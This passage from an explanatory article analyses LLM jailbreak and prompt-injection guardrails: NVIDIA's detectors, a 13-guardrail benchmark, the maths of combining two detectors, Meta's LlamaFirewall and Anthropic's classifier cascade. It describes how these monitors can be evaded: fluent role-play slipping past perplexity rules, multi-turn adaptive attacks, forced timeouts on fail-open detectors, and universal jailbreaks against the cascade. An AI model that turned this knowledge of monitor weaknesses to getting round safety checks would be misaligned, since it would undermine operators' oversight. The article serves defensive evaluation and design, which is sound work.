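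The first rule divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags anything above 89.79. A prompt with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 25 scores 120 and is flagged, while one with a length of 100 and the same perplexity scores 4 and is not. The rule therefore flags long, fluent text, such as an elaborate role-play script. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* says it uses perplexity because jailbreaks typically have more of it, but under this rule higher perplexity makes a prompt less likely to be flagged.

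NVIDIA chose a threshold of 89.79 because it was the mean score of the jailbreaks in its data. A few jailbreaks with very high scores pull that mean far above the median of 47.32, so most jailbreaks fall below the threshold. The rule catches 31.19% of them and flags 7.44% of the harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold to 12.90 would catch three quarters of the jailbreaks, but it would also flag more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. NVIDIA found that the false alarms included some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled system prompts. A long, well-written customer complaint could probably trigger the rule too.

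The second rule measures perplexity separately at the beginning and end of inputs longer than 20 words, and flags the input if either value exceeds 1,845.65. It is meant for attacks like GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of tokens, which usually looks like gibberish, to add to a request so that the model complies. NVIDIA reports that the rule catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04% of harmless ones. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, which guaranteed a score of about 49. The false-positive rate is more informative because the harmless prompts weren't used to choose the threshold.

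Neither rule checks what the user wants. A short role-play request in normal English is too brief to trigger the first rule and too fluent to trigger the second. Both rules are designed only for English, and NVIDIA warns that they raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code.

The rules are fast only on the right hardware. NVIDIA ran the detector in its own container and measured an average of 115 milliseconds per prompt on a GPU and 2,057 milliseconds on a CPU. The CPU average is longer than the median time of OpenAI's default judge, which reads the conversation and catches far more.

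### NVIDIA's trained classifier

The classifier, a separate component, first runs the prompt through an embedding model, which turns the text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A random forest then classifies the list by combining the outputs of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, into a single verdict. The embedding model accepts up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as Prompt Guard, so it can process a long role-play script in one pass.

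Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, describe how they built it at NVIDIA. They gathered 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, trained on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. They also compared the classifier with the first version of Prompt Guard on two other collections:

| Test set | NVIDIA classifier: miss rate | NVIDIA classifier: false-positive rate | Prompt Guard 1: miss rate | Prompt Guard 1: false-positive rate |
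|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of NVIDIA's data | 21.9% | 0.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 18.7% | 2.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 50.7% |

The classifier rarely raises a false alarm on any of the three sets, but its miss rate ranges from 4% to 81%. Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic set because it contains prompts people shared online. It is also more similar to their training data than ToxicChat, the other outside collection, is, because much of the training data came from the JailbreakHub research group's collection of shared jailbreaks. The 4% miss rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well the classifier catches unfamiliar attacks. ToxicChat is a better guide because it comes from a different source, and the classifier missed 81% of its jailbreaks.

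NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* model card gives only the JailbreakHub result. It also lists different training data from the paper, although the scores are identical. An operator who read only the card would expect the classifier to miss about one in 23 jailbreaks.

Galinkin and Sablotny also tested a general language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as a judge. It flagged 34% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat and 72% of those in JailbreakHub, and they concluded that general models were still not very effective. OpenAI's results with gpt-4.1 suggest that this conclusion is outdated and that the weakness lay largely in the model they tested, although OpenAI used an easier set of harmless examples.

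NVIDIA's classifier is meant to detect a broad range of jailbreaks, but it needs less computation than OpenAI's judge because it reads only one prompt, generates no text and doesn't require a large model. However, it can recognise only prompts that resemble the jailbreaks in its training data, and it can't detect intent that emerges slowly over a conversation.

If the server for either the detector's rules or its classifier is unreachable, times out or returns an error, NVIDIA's library lets the request through. It logs the failure but returns no error to the application, so an operator who doesn't monitor the server may not notice that the protection is gone.

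### Comparing 13 guardrails on security, delay and ordinary use

The vendors' tests use different attacks, equipment and harmless examples, but Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, ran 13 guardrail configurations against the same nine jailbreak methods. They sort guardrails by technique. Rule-based guardrails apply fixed procedures, model-based ones use a small classifier or signals such as gradients from the guarded model, and LLM-based ones have a language model make the judgement. They also record whether a guardrail acts before, during or after the model writes its reply, and whether it checks tokens, a whole prompt or the wider session.

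They use two measures of security. The pass rate is the share of jailbreaks that get past the guardrail. The attack success rate is the share that get past the guardrail and make the model comply. *SelfGrader* (2026), a later paper on jailbreak detection, uses the same two measures. Operators care about the attack success rate, but the model's own refusals lower it too, which makes the guardrail look more effective than it is.

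The table shows six of the 13 configurations. The last three columns are relative scores, where 1 is the best result among the 13 and 0 is the worst. Wang and colleagues report the highest and lowest attack success rates directly. The approximate values come from converting their relative scores back into percentages.

| Guardrail | Technique | Attack success rate | Speed | Memory use | Few false alarms |
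|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | rule-based | 30.3% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | model-based | about 16% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| GradientCuff | model-based | about 15% | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| WildGuard, prompt only | LLM-based | about 14% | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| WildGuard, prompt and reply | LLM-based | about 16% | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| GuardReasoner, prompt only | LLM-based | 13.5% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

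SmoothLLM makes small random changes to the prompt and checks the model's replies for certain keywords. This defense works mainly against attacks that depend on an exact string, like GCG, and it did worst overall. GuardReasoner, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did best on security but used the most memory and was among the slowest. GradientCuff needs almost no extra memory but was also among the slowest, because it tests how the guarded model responds to variations of the input. Most of the other guardrails added no more than half a second.

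Prompt Guard's attack success rate in this table is surprisingly close to GuardReasoner's, only about three percentage points higher, though it uses a tiny fraction of the compute. But it did poorly on the pass rate, with a relative score of 0.44 against GuardReasoner's 0.83, so the model behind it evidently refused many of the jailbreaks that Prompt Guard let through. The gap in attack success rate would probably be wider with a model that refuses less.

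Wang and colleagues also combine their five measures into one score with equal weights. Prompt Guard ranks first on this score and the prompt-only GuardReasoner last, but the ranking depends heavily on the weights. Delay and memory together count as much as the two security measures, which may suit a free chatbot but not an assistant with access to customer records.

The two WildGuard rows show that reading the model's reply as well as the prompt can reduce false alarms. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which are designed to look suspicious, when it read only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it also read the reply. For example, a prompt about a poison may look alarming until the reply turns out to be about keeping pets safe. However, a guardrail that reads the reply has to wait for the model to finish writing it. One that reads only the prompt can stop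 an attack before the model starts, which saves the time and expense of generating a reply.

Guardrails that read the dialogue history still missed some attacks that spread their intent over several turns. Wang and colleagues tested three of these guardrails against ActorAttack, a multi-turn jailbreak, and more than 10% of the attacks succeeded against each. X-Teaming, which adapts its next message to the model's responses, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the guardrails they tested, including these three. GradientCuff did best against X-Teaming, but 64% of the attacks still succeeded. OpenAI's judge was not in this comparison. Its perfect recall with gpt-4.1 was measured on fixed collections of multi-turn attacks, which can't adjust when a detector blocks them.

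### Can a jailbreak detector replace the injection detector?

If a broad detector also caught prompt injections, an operator could drop the narrow one. Wang and colleagues tested this with five LLM-based guardrails that read only the prompt. They gave each guardrail 203 injection samples from a public collection by the company deepset and counted how many got through.

| Guardrail | Injections that passed | Injections caught |
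|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| SelfDefend, intent version | 74.9% | 25.1% |
| GuardReasoner | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| WildGuard | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| SelfDefend, direct version | 51.2% | 48.8% |

None caught even half of the injections. The direct version of SelfDefend, which looks for harmful parts of a prompt, came closest, but it also had the highest false-positive rate of all 13 configurations on OR-Bench, at 22.1%. Part of its lead may come from flagging more inputs in general, but the injection test contained no harmless inputs, so it can't show how much.

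Wang and colleagues had also wondered whether the injections would take over the guardrails, which are themselves language models and could in principle follow an instruction in the text they inspect. The guardrails instead continued to check the text as intended and usually flagged nothing. One would expect this from a detector of harmful content, since the action requested in an injection can look entirely innocent.

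These results are good evidence against relying on any of the five to catch injections. They don't show that a narrow detector would have done better, because Wang and colleagues did not run one on the same samples. The samples are also standalone prompts, which are closer to direct injection than to instructions buried in a long e-mail or a table. OpenAI's Jailbreak check might do better than the five on standalone prompts, since it checks for attempts to override system instructions. But it would not catch the poisoned e-mail in the support assistant's inbox, because only the injection check runs on tool results in OpenAI's agent framework.

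## How two verdicts combine: missed attacks, false alarms and cost

Jailbreak guardrails can miss most injections, so an operator worried about both kinds of attack has reason to run two detectors. The pipeline then needs a rule for messages that only one detector flags. This rule usually affects missed attacks, false alarms and cost much more than the order of the detectors does.

### Three rules for two verdicts

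Doctors also order cheap tests before expensive ones, and Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe three ways to combine two results. Under "believe the positive", a patient counts as ill if either test is positive. Under "believe the negative", both tests must be positive. Under "believe the extreme", doctors run the second test only on patients whose first result was indeterminate. Similarly, a guard pipeline can block an input if either detector flags it, block it only if both do, or block or allow it based on the first detector's result and run the second only if that result is indeterminate.

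Let c₁ and c₂ be the money, computing time or delay needed to run the first and second detectors on one input, and let b be the first detector's flag rate. Under block-on-either, the pipeline blocks whatever the first detector flags, so the second runs only on the remaining share, 1 − b, and the average per input is c₁ + (1 − b)c₂. Under block-on-both, the pipeline allows whatever the first detector doesn't flag, so the second runs only on the flagged share and the average is c₁ + b·c₂.

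The escalation rule uses two thresholds on the first detector's score. The first detector blocks inputs that score above the upper threshold, allows those below the lower one, and escalates the rest to the second detector. If a share u of inputs is escalated, the average cost per input is c₁ + u·c₂. Block-on-either is the special case where the first detector never allows an input by itself, and block-on-both is the special case where it never blocks one by itself.

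Meta's CodeShield, a scanner for insecure code described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), is a working example of the formula applied to latency. It runs a quick check of about 60 ms on every input and escalates about 10% of inputs to an analysis that takes about 300 ms. The average is about 60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 ms, compared with 300 ms for running the deeper analysis on everything.

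The table also gives recall and false-positive rates, assuming the detectors make independent errors. The second detector is then no more likely to miss an attack the first missed than one it caught, and likewise for false alarms. Here r₁ and r₂ are the detectors' recalls on one type of attack, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates. For the escalation rule, the first detector blocks a share h of attacks and escalates a share e, and h′ and e′ are the corresponding shares for harmless inputs.

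| Rule | Average cost | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-on-either | c₁ + (1 − b)c₂ | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| Block-on-both | c₁ + b·c₂ | r₁r₂ | f₁f₂ |
| Block, allow or escalate | c₁ + u·c₂ | h + e·r₂ | h′ + e′·f₂ |

### An invented example with a million requests

Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are injections, 1,000 are jailbreaks and 998,000 are harmless. Both detectors read the same text and make independent errors. The numbers are invented, but the gap in speed between the detectors is similar to the one between a small classifier and an LLM judge.

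| | Narrow injection detector | Broad jailbreak detector |
|---|---|---|
| Injections caught | 80% | 50% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 5% | 90% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 1% |
| Time per request | 0.5 ms | 1,500 ms |

The narrow detector flags 800 injections, 50 jailbreaks and 4,990 harmless requests. That makes 5,840 flags in a million, so b is 0.584%. If the narrow detector runs first, the formulas give these results:

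| Arrangement | Injections caught | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Precision | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow detector alone | 800 | 50 | 4,990 | 15% | 0.5 ms |
| Broad detector alone | 500 | 900 | 9,980 | 12% | 1,500 ms |
| Block-on-either | 900 | 905 | 14,920 | 11% | 1,492 ms |
| Block-on-both | 400 | 45 | 50 | 90% | 9 ms |

Block-on-either catches 400 more injections and 5 more jailbreaks than the broad detector alone, but it also raises 4,940 more false alarms. It cuts the mean delay by only 8 ms, or about 0.5%. The percentage saved can't exceed the narrow detector's flag rate, because the broad detector still has to process every request that the narrow one doesn't flag. To save 10%, the narrow detector would have to block about a tenth of all requests, and since only 0.2% of requests are attacks, nearly all of those blocks would be false alarms. In this arrangement,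 the reason to run the narrow detector is to catch more injections.

The two detectors' false alarms add up almost completely, so a vendor's figures for one detector don't apply to the whole pipeline. Meta reports Prompt Guard 2's recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but adding another detector that also runs at 1% brings the pipeline's rate close to 2%. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise at least one threshold, which loses some recall.

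Blocking a prompt only when both detectors flag it is over 99% faster than running the broad detector alone, and nine out of ten blocks are correct. But this rule misses 955 of the 1,000 jailbreaks. An operator who monitored only precision and delay wouldn't notice the missed jailbreaks and would think the pipeline was working extremely well.

The escalation rule has the same weakness if the first detector is narrow. Suppose the narrow detector blocks the same requests as before and escalates a further 10% of injections, 5% of jailbreaks and 2% of harmless requests. The mean delay is about 31 ms, and the pipeline catches 850 injections but only 95 jailbreaks. Even with a perfect second detector, it would catch at most 100 jailbreaks, because the narrow detector allows the other 900 without escalating them.

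### How much a clean verdict is worth

In the example, 1 in 1,000 requests is a jailbreak. The narrow detector leaves 994,160 requests unflagged, and 950 of them are jailbreaks, so a clean verdict lowers the chance of a jailbreak only to about 1 in 1,046. The same verdict lowers the chance of an injection from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,970.

A clean verdict from the prompt-injection detector is useful evidence that an input contains no injection, but practically no evidence that it contains no jailbreak. The detector may block an input early, but any input it passes that could contain a jailbreak must still go to the jailbreak detector. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same danger in medicine. If doctors run a second test only after a positive first test, a patient whose first result is a false negative never gets the second test, however sensitive it is.

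### When the detectors make the same mistakes

Real detectors' errors may not be independent. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests' errors relate to each other.

Some limits hold even without assuming independence. An attack that both detectors catch counts towards both recalls, so the recall of block-on-either plus the recall of block-on-both always equals r₁ + r₂. For injections in the example, this sum is 130%. Block-on-either can't catch more than 100%, so block-on-both must catch at least 30%, and it can't catch more than the 50% that the broad detector catches. Block-on-either therefore catches between 80% and 100%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*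 gives two of these limits in general form. Recall under block-on-both is never below r₁ + r₂ − 1, and the false-positive rate under block-on-either is never above f₁ + f₂. In the example, block-on-either would flag at most 1.5% of harmless requests, barely more than the 1.495% predicted under independence.

A covariance term, C, measures how far the detectors depart from independence. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, uses formulas of this form:

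recall under block-on-both = r₁r₂ + C

recall under block-on-either = 1 − [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + C]

C is positive if the detectors tend to catch and miss the same attacks, and this lowers the recall of block-on-either. On harmless inputs, overlap helps block-on-either, because false alarms on the same input count only once. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that the equivalent rule for medical tests works best when the two tests disagree about people who have the condition and agree about healthy people. Block-on-either therefore works best with detectors that miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same harmless text. Block-on-both works best with detectors that miss the same attacks but raise false alarms on different harmless text.

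Overall catch rates from a benchmark that mixes attack types can give the wrong idea of how much the two detectors overlap. Across all 2,000 attacks in the example, the narrow detector catches 42.5% and the broad one 70%. If the detectors were independent, block-on-either would catch 83%. It catches 90% because each detector is strong on the type the other tends to miss. Operators should therefore apply the formulas to each attack type separately.

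Production logs won't show the overlap either, because under block-on-either the second detector never runs on inputs the first has blocked. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates from this kind of sequential testing are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for the sequential design. The simplest solution is to run both detectors on every input in a sample of traffic and have people label those inputs.

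### Which detector should go first

Under block-on-either, the order has no effect on which inputs the pipeline blocks, provided that neither detector alters the text. It affects only the cost. Let b₁ and b₂ be the two detectors' flag rates on all traffic. Running detector 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − b₁)c₂, and running detector 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − b₂)c₁. Both expressions contain c₁ + c₂, so the comparison comes down to the savings, b₁c₂ and b₂c₁. Detector 1 should go first when b₁c₂ is larger, which is the same as

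c₁/b₁ < c₂/b₂.

Each ratio is a detector's running time per flag, which in the example is about 86 ms for the narrow detector and about 132,000 ms for the broad one. The narrow detector should clearly run first, but running it last would add only 9 ms to the mean delay.

Running the faster detector first can increase the average time per request. Suppose one detector takes 10 ms and flags 1% of traffic, another takes 50 ms and flags 20%, and whichever runs second skips traffic the first has flagged. The slower detector should go first because it takes 250 ms per flag, compared with 1,000 ms for the faster one. That order takes 58 ms on average, and the reverse takes 59.5 ms.

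*Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves the rule for any number of filters. If two neighbouring filters are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers the expected cost, and repeating such swaps produces the best sequence. In simulations of 500 sets of 50 filters, the rule never had a higher cost than putting the cheapest or the most selective filter first. However, the simulated filters rejected up to 60% of items, and a detector that flags about 1% of traffic saves little in any position.

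The proof assumes that the filters' verdicts are independent. Two detectors don't need this assumption, because the formulas above use only each detector's flag rate on all traffic. With three, the second saves work for the third only by flagging inputs that the first let through. If the first two usually flag the same inputs, the second saves much less work than it would if their verdicts were independent.

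Database engineers use an equivalent rule to order the conditions in a query. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) calls the problem solved only when the exact costs and pass rates are available. In a guard pipeline, flag rates change with the traffic, for example during a wave of attacks. For filters evaluated by a language model, *Larch* (2026) estimates the pass rates for each document and then computes the lowest-cost order. The invented pipeline doesn't need this, because the costs per flag differ by a factor of about 1,500 and no plausible change in traffic would reverse the order.

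Block-on-both has a different ordering rule, because the second detector only needs to run on inputs the first one flags. Detector 1 should go first when c₁/(1 − b₁) is below c₂/(1 − b₂). When both flag rates are low, the detector with the smaller c should nearly always go first.

All of this applies only when both detectors read the same text. OpenAI's injection and jailbreak checks run at different inspection points, so they read different text. Neither check reduces the other's work on a given text, so their costs add up. The only saving comes when one check stops the whole run, which makes the later checks unnecessary.

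The checks are further apart when several agents run in a chain. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, while tool checks run on the tools they are attached to. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put a check next to any tool that can cause side effects.

### Running detectors in sequence or in parallel

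An operator can also run both detectors in parallel, so the total wait is only as long as the slower detector takes. Two LLM judges that take 1,500 ms each would take 1,500 ms in parallel and 3,000 ms in sequence. In the invented example, running the narrow detector in parallel would save at most half a millisecond, because that is all the time it takes, and the pipeline would start the broad detector even on requests the narrow one then blocks.

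NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* recommends running checks in parallel when they don't depend on each other and mostly wait for an outside service, such as a language model. It advises against this for checks that keep the local processor busy, which may gain nothing from it, and for checks that change the input, for example by masking a name. Another check might read the text before or after the change, so the verdict could depend on the timing.

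Running the detectors alongside the guarded model saves more time. If the model needs 3 seconds to write a reply and the detectors need 1.5, the user waits 4.5 seconds when they run in sequence but only 3 when they run in parallel. NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation* describes an experimental version of this for the IORails library, which starts the input checks and the model together and holds the reply until the checks finish. If the checks find an attack, IORails cancels or discards the reply. In NVIDIA's illustration, 2% of requests are unsafe, so the other 98% avoid the delay, but the operator pays to generate some text that is never used.

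This removes most of the remaining speed advantage of running the narrow detector first under block-on-either. If the broad detector finishes before the model does, the 8 ms that the narrow one saves in the example makes no difference to the user, although it still saves a little computing time.

Running the checks in parallel with the model is riskier when the model can use tools. According to *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building software kit, input checks run in parallel by default, and the agent may already have run tools by the time a check detects an attack. Discarding the reply doesn't take back an e-mail the assistant has sent or restore a customer table it has deleted. A developer can instead set the check to finish before the agent starts. OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and it is the safer choice for the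 support assistant.

### What happens when a detector fails

A detector on another server will sometimes time out or return an error, and the pipeline then has to either pass the input unchecked or block it. Many products pass it. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response still has the normal success code, 200, so the developer's software can detect the failure only by checking the filter results for an error message. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, requests also continue unscreened when Model Armor, Google's screening service, is unreachable or has an internal error.

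OpenAI's guardrail software also passes the input by default, but a developer can make it raise an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the stricter mode "fail-secure". The terms match those for electric door locks, where a fail-safe lock opens in a power cut, but a developer could easily think "fail-safe" means the software blocks the request.

Suppose the broad detector in the invented example fails at random on 1% of the requests that reach it. Under block-on-either, treating a failure as a pass lowers the share of jailbreaks caught from 90.5% to 89.6%. Treating it as a block stops about 9,800 harmless requests on top of the 14,920 false alarms. Passing the input looks reasonable for a chatbot without tools if failures are random, but they may not be. If long or unusual inputs cause timeouts, an attacker can try to cause one on purpose, which would leave only the narrow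 detector, and that catches just 5% of jailbreaks.

Blocking on failure stops far fewer requests under block-on-both, because the broad detector would read only 5,840 of them. A 1% failure rate would affect about 58. The narrow detector has already flagged those requests, so an operator who uses block-on-both has little reason to let them through.

The decision can also depend on what the model is about to do. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking a sensitive tool call if its review times out or becomes unavailable. It also describes how to pause a run until a person approves an action. While a detector is down, the support assistant could still answer a question about a parcel but hold any command that changes the database until a person approves it.

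### What Meta measured with two detectors

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested two detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck, separately and together. Both are part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail framework. AlignmentCheck is an LLM that audits an agent's reasoning and actions. After each step, it compares the agent's latest action with the user's request to judge whether the agent is pursuing some other goal. It resembles OpenAI's injection check, except that it reads the agent's written reasoning and does not read tool results directly.

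The evaluation used recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, in which ten language models each attempted 97 tasks, once normally and once under attack. Prompt Guard 2 scanned the user's messages and the tool results, and AlignmentCheck scanned the agent's own messages. Under this block-on-either rule, a flag from either detector at any point counted as a detection. A flagged attack counted as prevented, and a flag on a task the agent had completed normally counted as a failed task.

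| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped 57% of the attacks that would have succeeded, less than the 81.2% that Meta reports for the same model elsewhere. The threshold is probably the reason, since the higher figure comes from a setting that reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by 3%, compared with only 1.5% here. AlignmentCheck stopped 84% of the attacks, but it also blocked nearly one in ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed.

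Together, the detectors let through more attacks than they would if their errors were independent. Prompt Guard 2 missed 42.7% of the attacks that succeeded without a detector (7.53 ÷ 17.63), and AlignmentCheck missed 16.4%. If the misses were independent, both would miss 0.427 × 0.164 = 7.0% of these attacks, which would leave an attack success rate of 1.23%. The measured rate was 1.75%, about 40% higher. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 39% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck missed, compared with 57% of all the attacks that succeeded without a detector, so some attacks were hard for both detectors to catch even though they read different messages.

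This overlap is fairly weak, corresponding to a correlation of about 0.16 between the detectors' misses, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always miss the same attacks. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to AlignmentCheck still removed about two fifths of the remaining successful attacks and lowered the agents' task completion rate by less than half a percentage point.

The false alarms overlapped too, which reduces the total number under block-on-either. The percentages in the table match 463, 456, 418 and 414 completed tasks out of 970. Prompt Guard 2 therefore wrongly blocked 7 tasks and AlignmentCheck 45, but together they blocked only 49, so 3 tasks triggered both. Three tasks are far too few to show that the detectors generally give the same verdict on harmless traffic.

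The security figures probably overstate how well the pipeline works. The planted instructions all came from one type of attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that Prompt Guard 2 may not be sufficient against more varied attacks. The attacks were also recorded, so the attackers couldn't change their approach after a detector caught them. And because a flag at any point counted as a success, some of the successes may have come after the harmful action.

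The experiment also doesn't show that Prompt Guard 2 saved AlignmentCheck any work, because both detectors scanned the recordings. In a live agent, they would still read different text. When Prompt Guard 2 flags a web page, LlamaFirewall drops the page and the agent carries on, so AlignmentCheck still has to examine every later action. In one sample run, the checks took 860 ms for the first action and 1,490 ms for the second. A smaller model would make AlignmentCheck faster, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that small Llama models blocked so many legitimate tasks that the agents became much less useful.

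Prompt Guard 2 can also help protect AlignmentCheck, which is a language model and so is open to injection itself. Meta reduces this risk by keeping raw tool results out of AlignmentCheck's input, but an agent can repeat a planted instruction in its own reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore suggest scanning AlignmentCheck's input with Prompt Guard 2 first, in which case both detectors read the same text.

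## Cascades in which both stages look for the same harm

A lightweight detector that clears most traffic saves nearly all the compute the heavier detector would use. In the invented pipeline, it also cleared 950 of the 1,000 jailbreaks, because it was looking for injections. A cascade sends only some inputs on to a heavier stage, and it can avoid most of these misses if both stages look for the same harm.

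A well-known cascade, described in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001), finds faces in photographs. It checks small windows of a picture at many positions and sizes, and nearly all of those windows contain no face. One test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows. The first stage compares the brightness of a few rectangles, since eyes are usually darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose, and takes about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it kept every face in a validation set. At that threshold it also kept 40% of the windows without a face. The 38 stages contain over 6,000 brightness comparisons, but the program makes only about ten per window on average because it discards a window as soon as any stage rejects it.

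A later stage cannot recover a face that an earlier one discarded, so Viola and Jones treat the false-negative rate as the key measure of such a filter. If each of the 38 stages lost 1% of the faces that reached it, the detector would find 68% of all faces. At 0.1% per stage, it would find 96%.

### One classifier for the prompt and the reply

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a cascade against jailbreaks. Its Constitutional Classifiers detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a document that sets out in ordinary language what Claude may and may not do. They learn to recognise harmful content, whether a request for a weapon is plainly worded or disguised. In its January 2026 announcement of a new version, Anthropic says the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks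 from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and refused another 0.38% of harmless queries.

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Some exchanges are harmful only when the prompt and reply are read together, so both classifiers can miss them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attacks of this kind also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

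Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes its reply, it reads each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt. If it flags the exchange, the system blocks the rest of the reply. The software stores its computations on earlier text, which reduces the compute needed for repeated checks. The team reused its existing input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, because it also worked on whole exchanges. The new system still used 50% more compute than the old one, which had used a smaller model to check replies.

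To compare the systems, Anthropic offered testers bounties of up to $25,000–35,000, depending on the campaign. Each tester looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system (about 19 per million) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (about 9 per million). Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one vulnerability that worked on all eight, which took 100 hours to find.

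Fifteen vulnerabilities are too few to establish that the exchange classifier is safer. If both systems were equally vulnerable and testers found vulnerabilities at random, two or fewer of the 15 would be in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference matters little, because earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

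### A first stage that can't refuse

Running an exchange classifier on all traffic is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The second stage is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first is an internal model about a third of its size and cost. Both look for the same weapons-related harm. The first stage sends any exchange it flags to the second, which alone decides whether to refuse the request.

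The team could therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the "vast majority" of attacks in its internal red-team data, though the paper gives no exact figure. The first stage sends about 10% of traffic to the second, and Claude would refuse all of it if the first stage could refuse on its own. The whole cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic, or about one in 280 escalated exchanges.

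The paper reports that the first stage accounts for about 77% of the system's cost, and the other figures reproduce this. Let the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange. The first stage then costs 1/3 on every exchange, and the second adds an average of 0.1 × 1:

average cost = 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433

first stage's share = 0.333 ÷ 0.433 = 77%

The smaller model uses most of the compute because it runs on all traffic. Even if it escalated nothing, the system would still use a third as much compute as running the second stage on all traffic.

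Cunningham and colleagues report that this system uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The second stage's newer model and more efficient software account for a 3-fold reduction, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The calculation above gives 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.433), so the published numbers don't match exactly, probably because several of them are rounded. With either figure, an operator who copied only the cascade should expect a much smaller reduction than 5.4-fold.

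Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or about 9 per million, the same rate as for the exchange classifier. No jailbreak from the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to a model without safeguards. In an abstract on the ICLR conference site, *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents this as protection against universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on most questions in a field. But a footnote in the full paper reports that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

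Experts can have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. In a separate account, Anthropic says it gave US and British government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. It is unclear from the footnote whether its experts had such access. The footnote experts' success still shows that a bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist.

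### Linear activation probes

To reduce the computation needed for the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues used an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The model already computes these lists of numbers at each layer as it processes text, so the probe adds very little work. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), agents increasingly rely on such probes to detect prompt injection, unsafe intent and policy violations.

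A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. At token t, its estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful is

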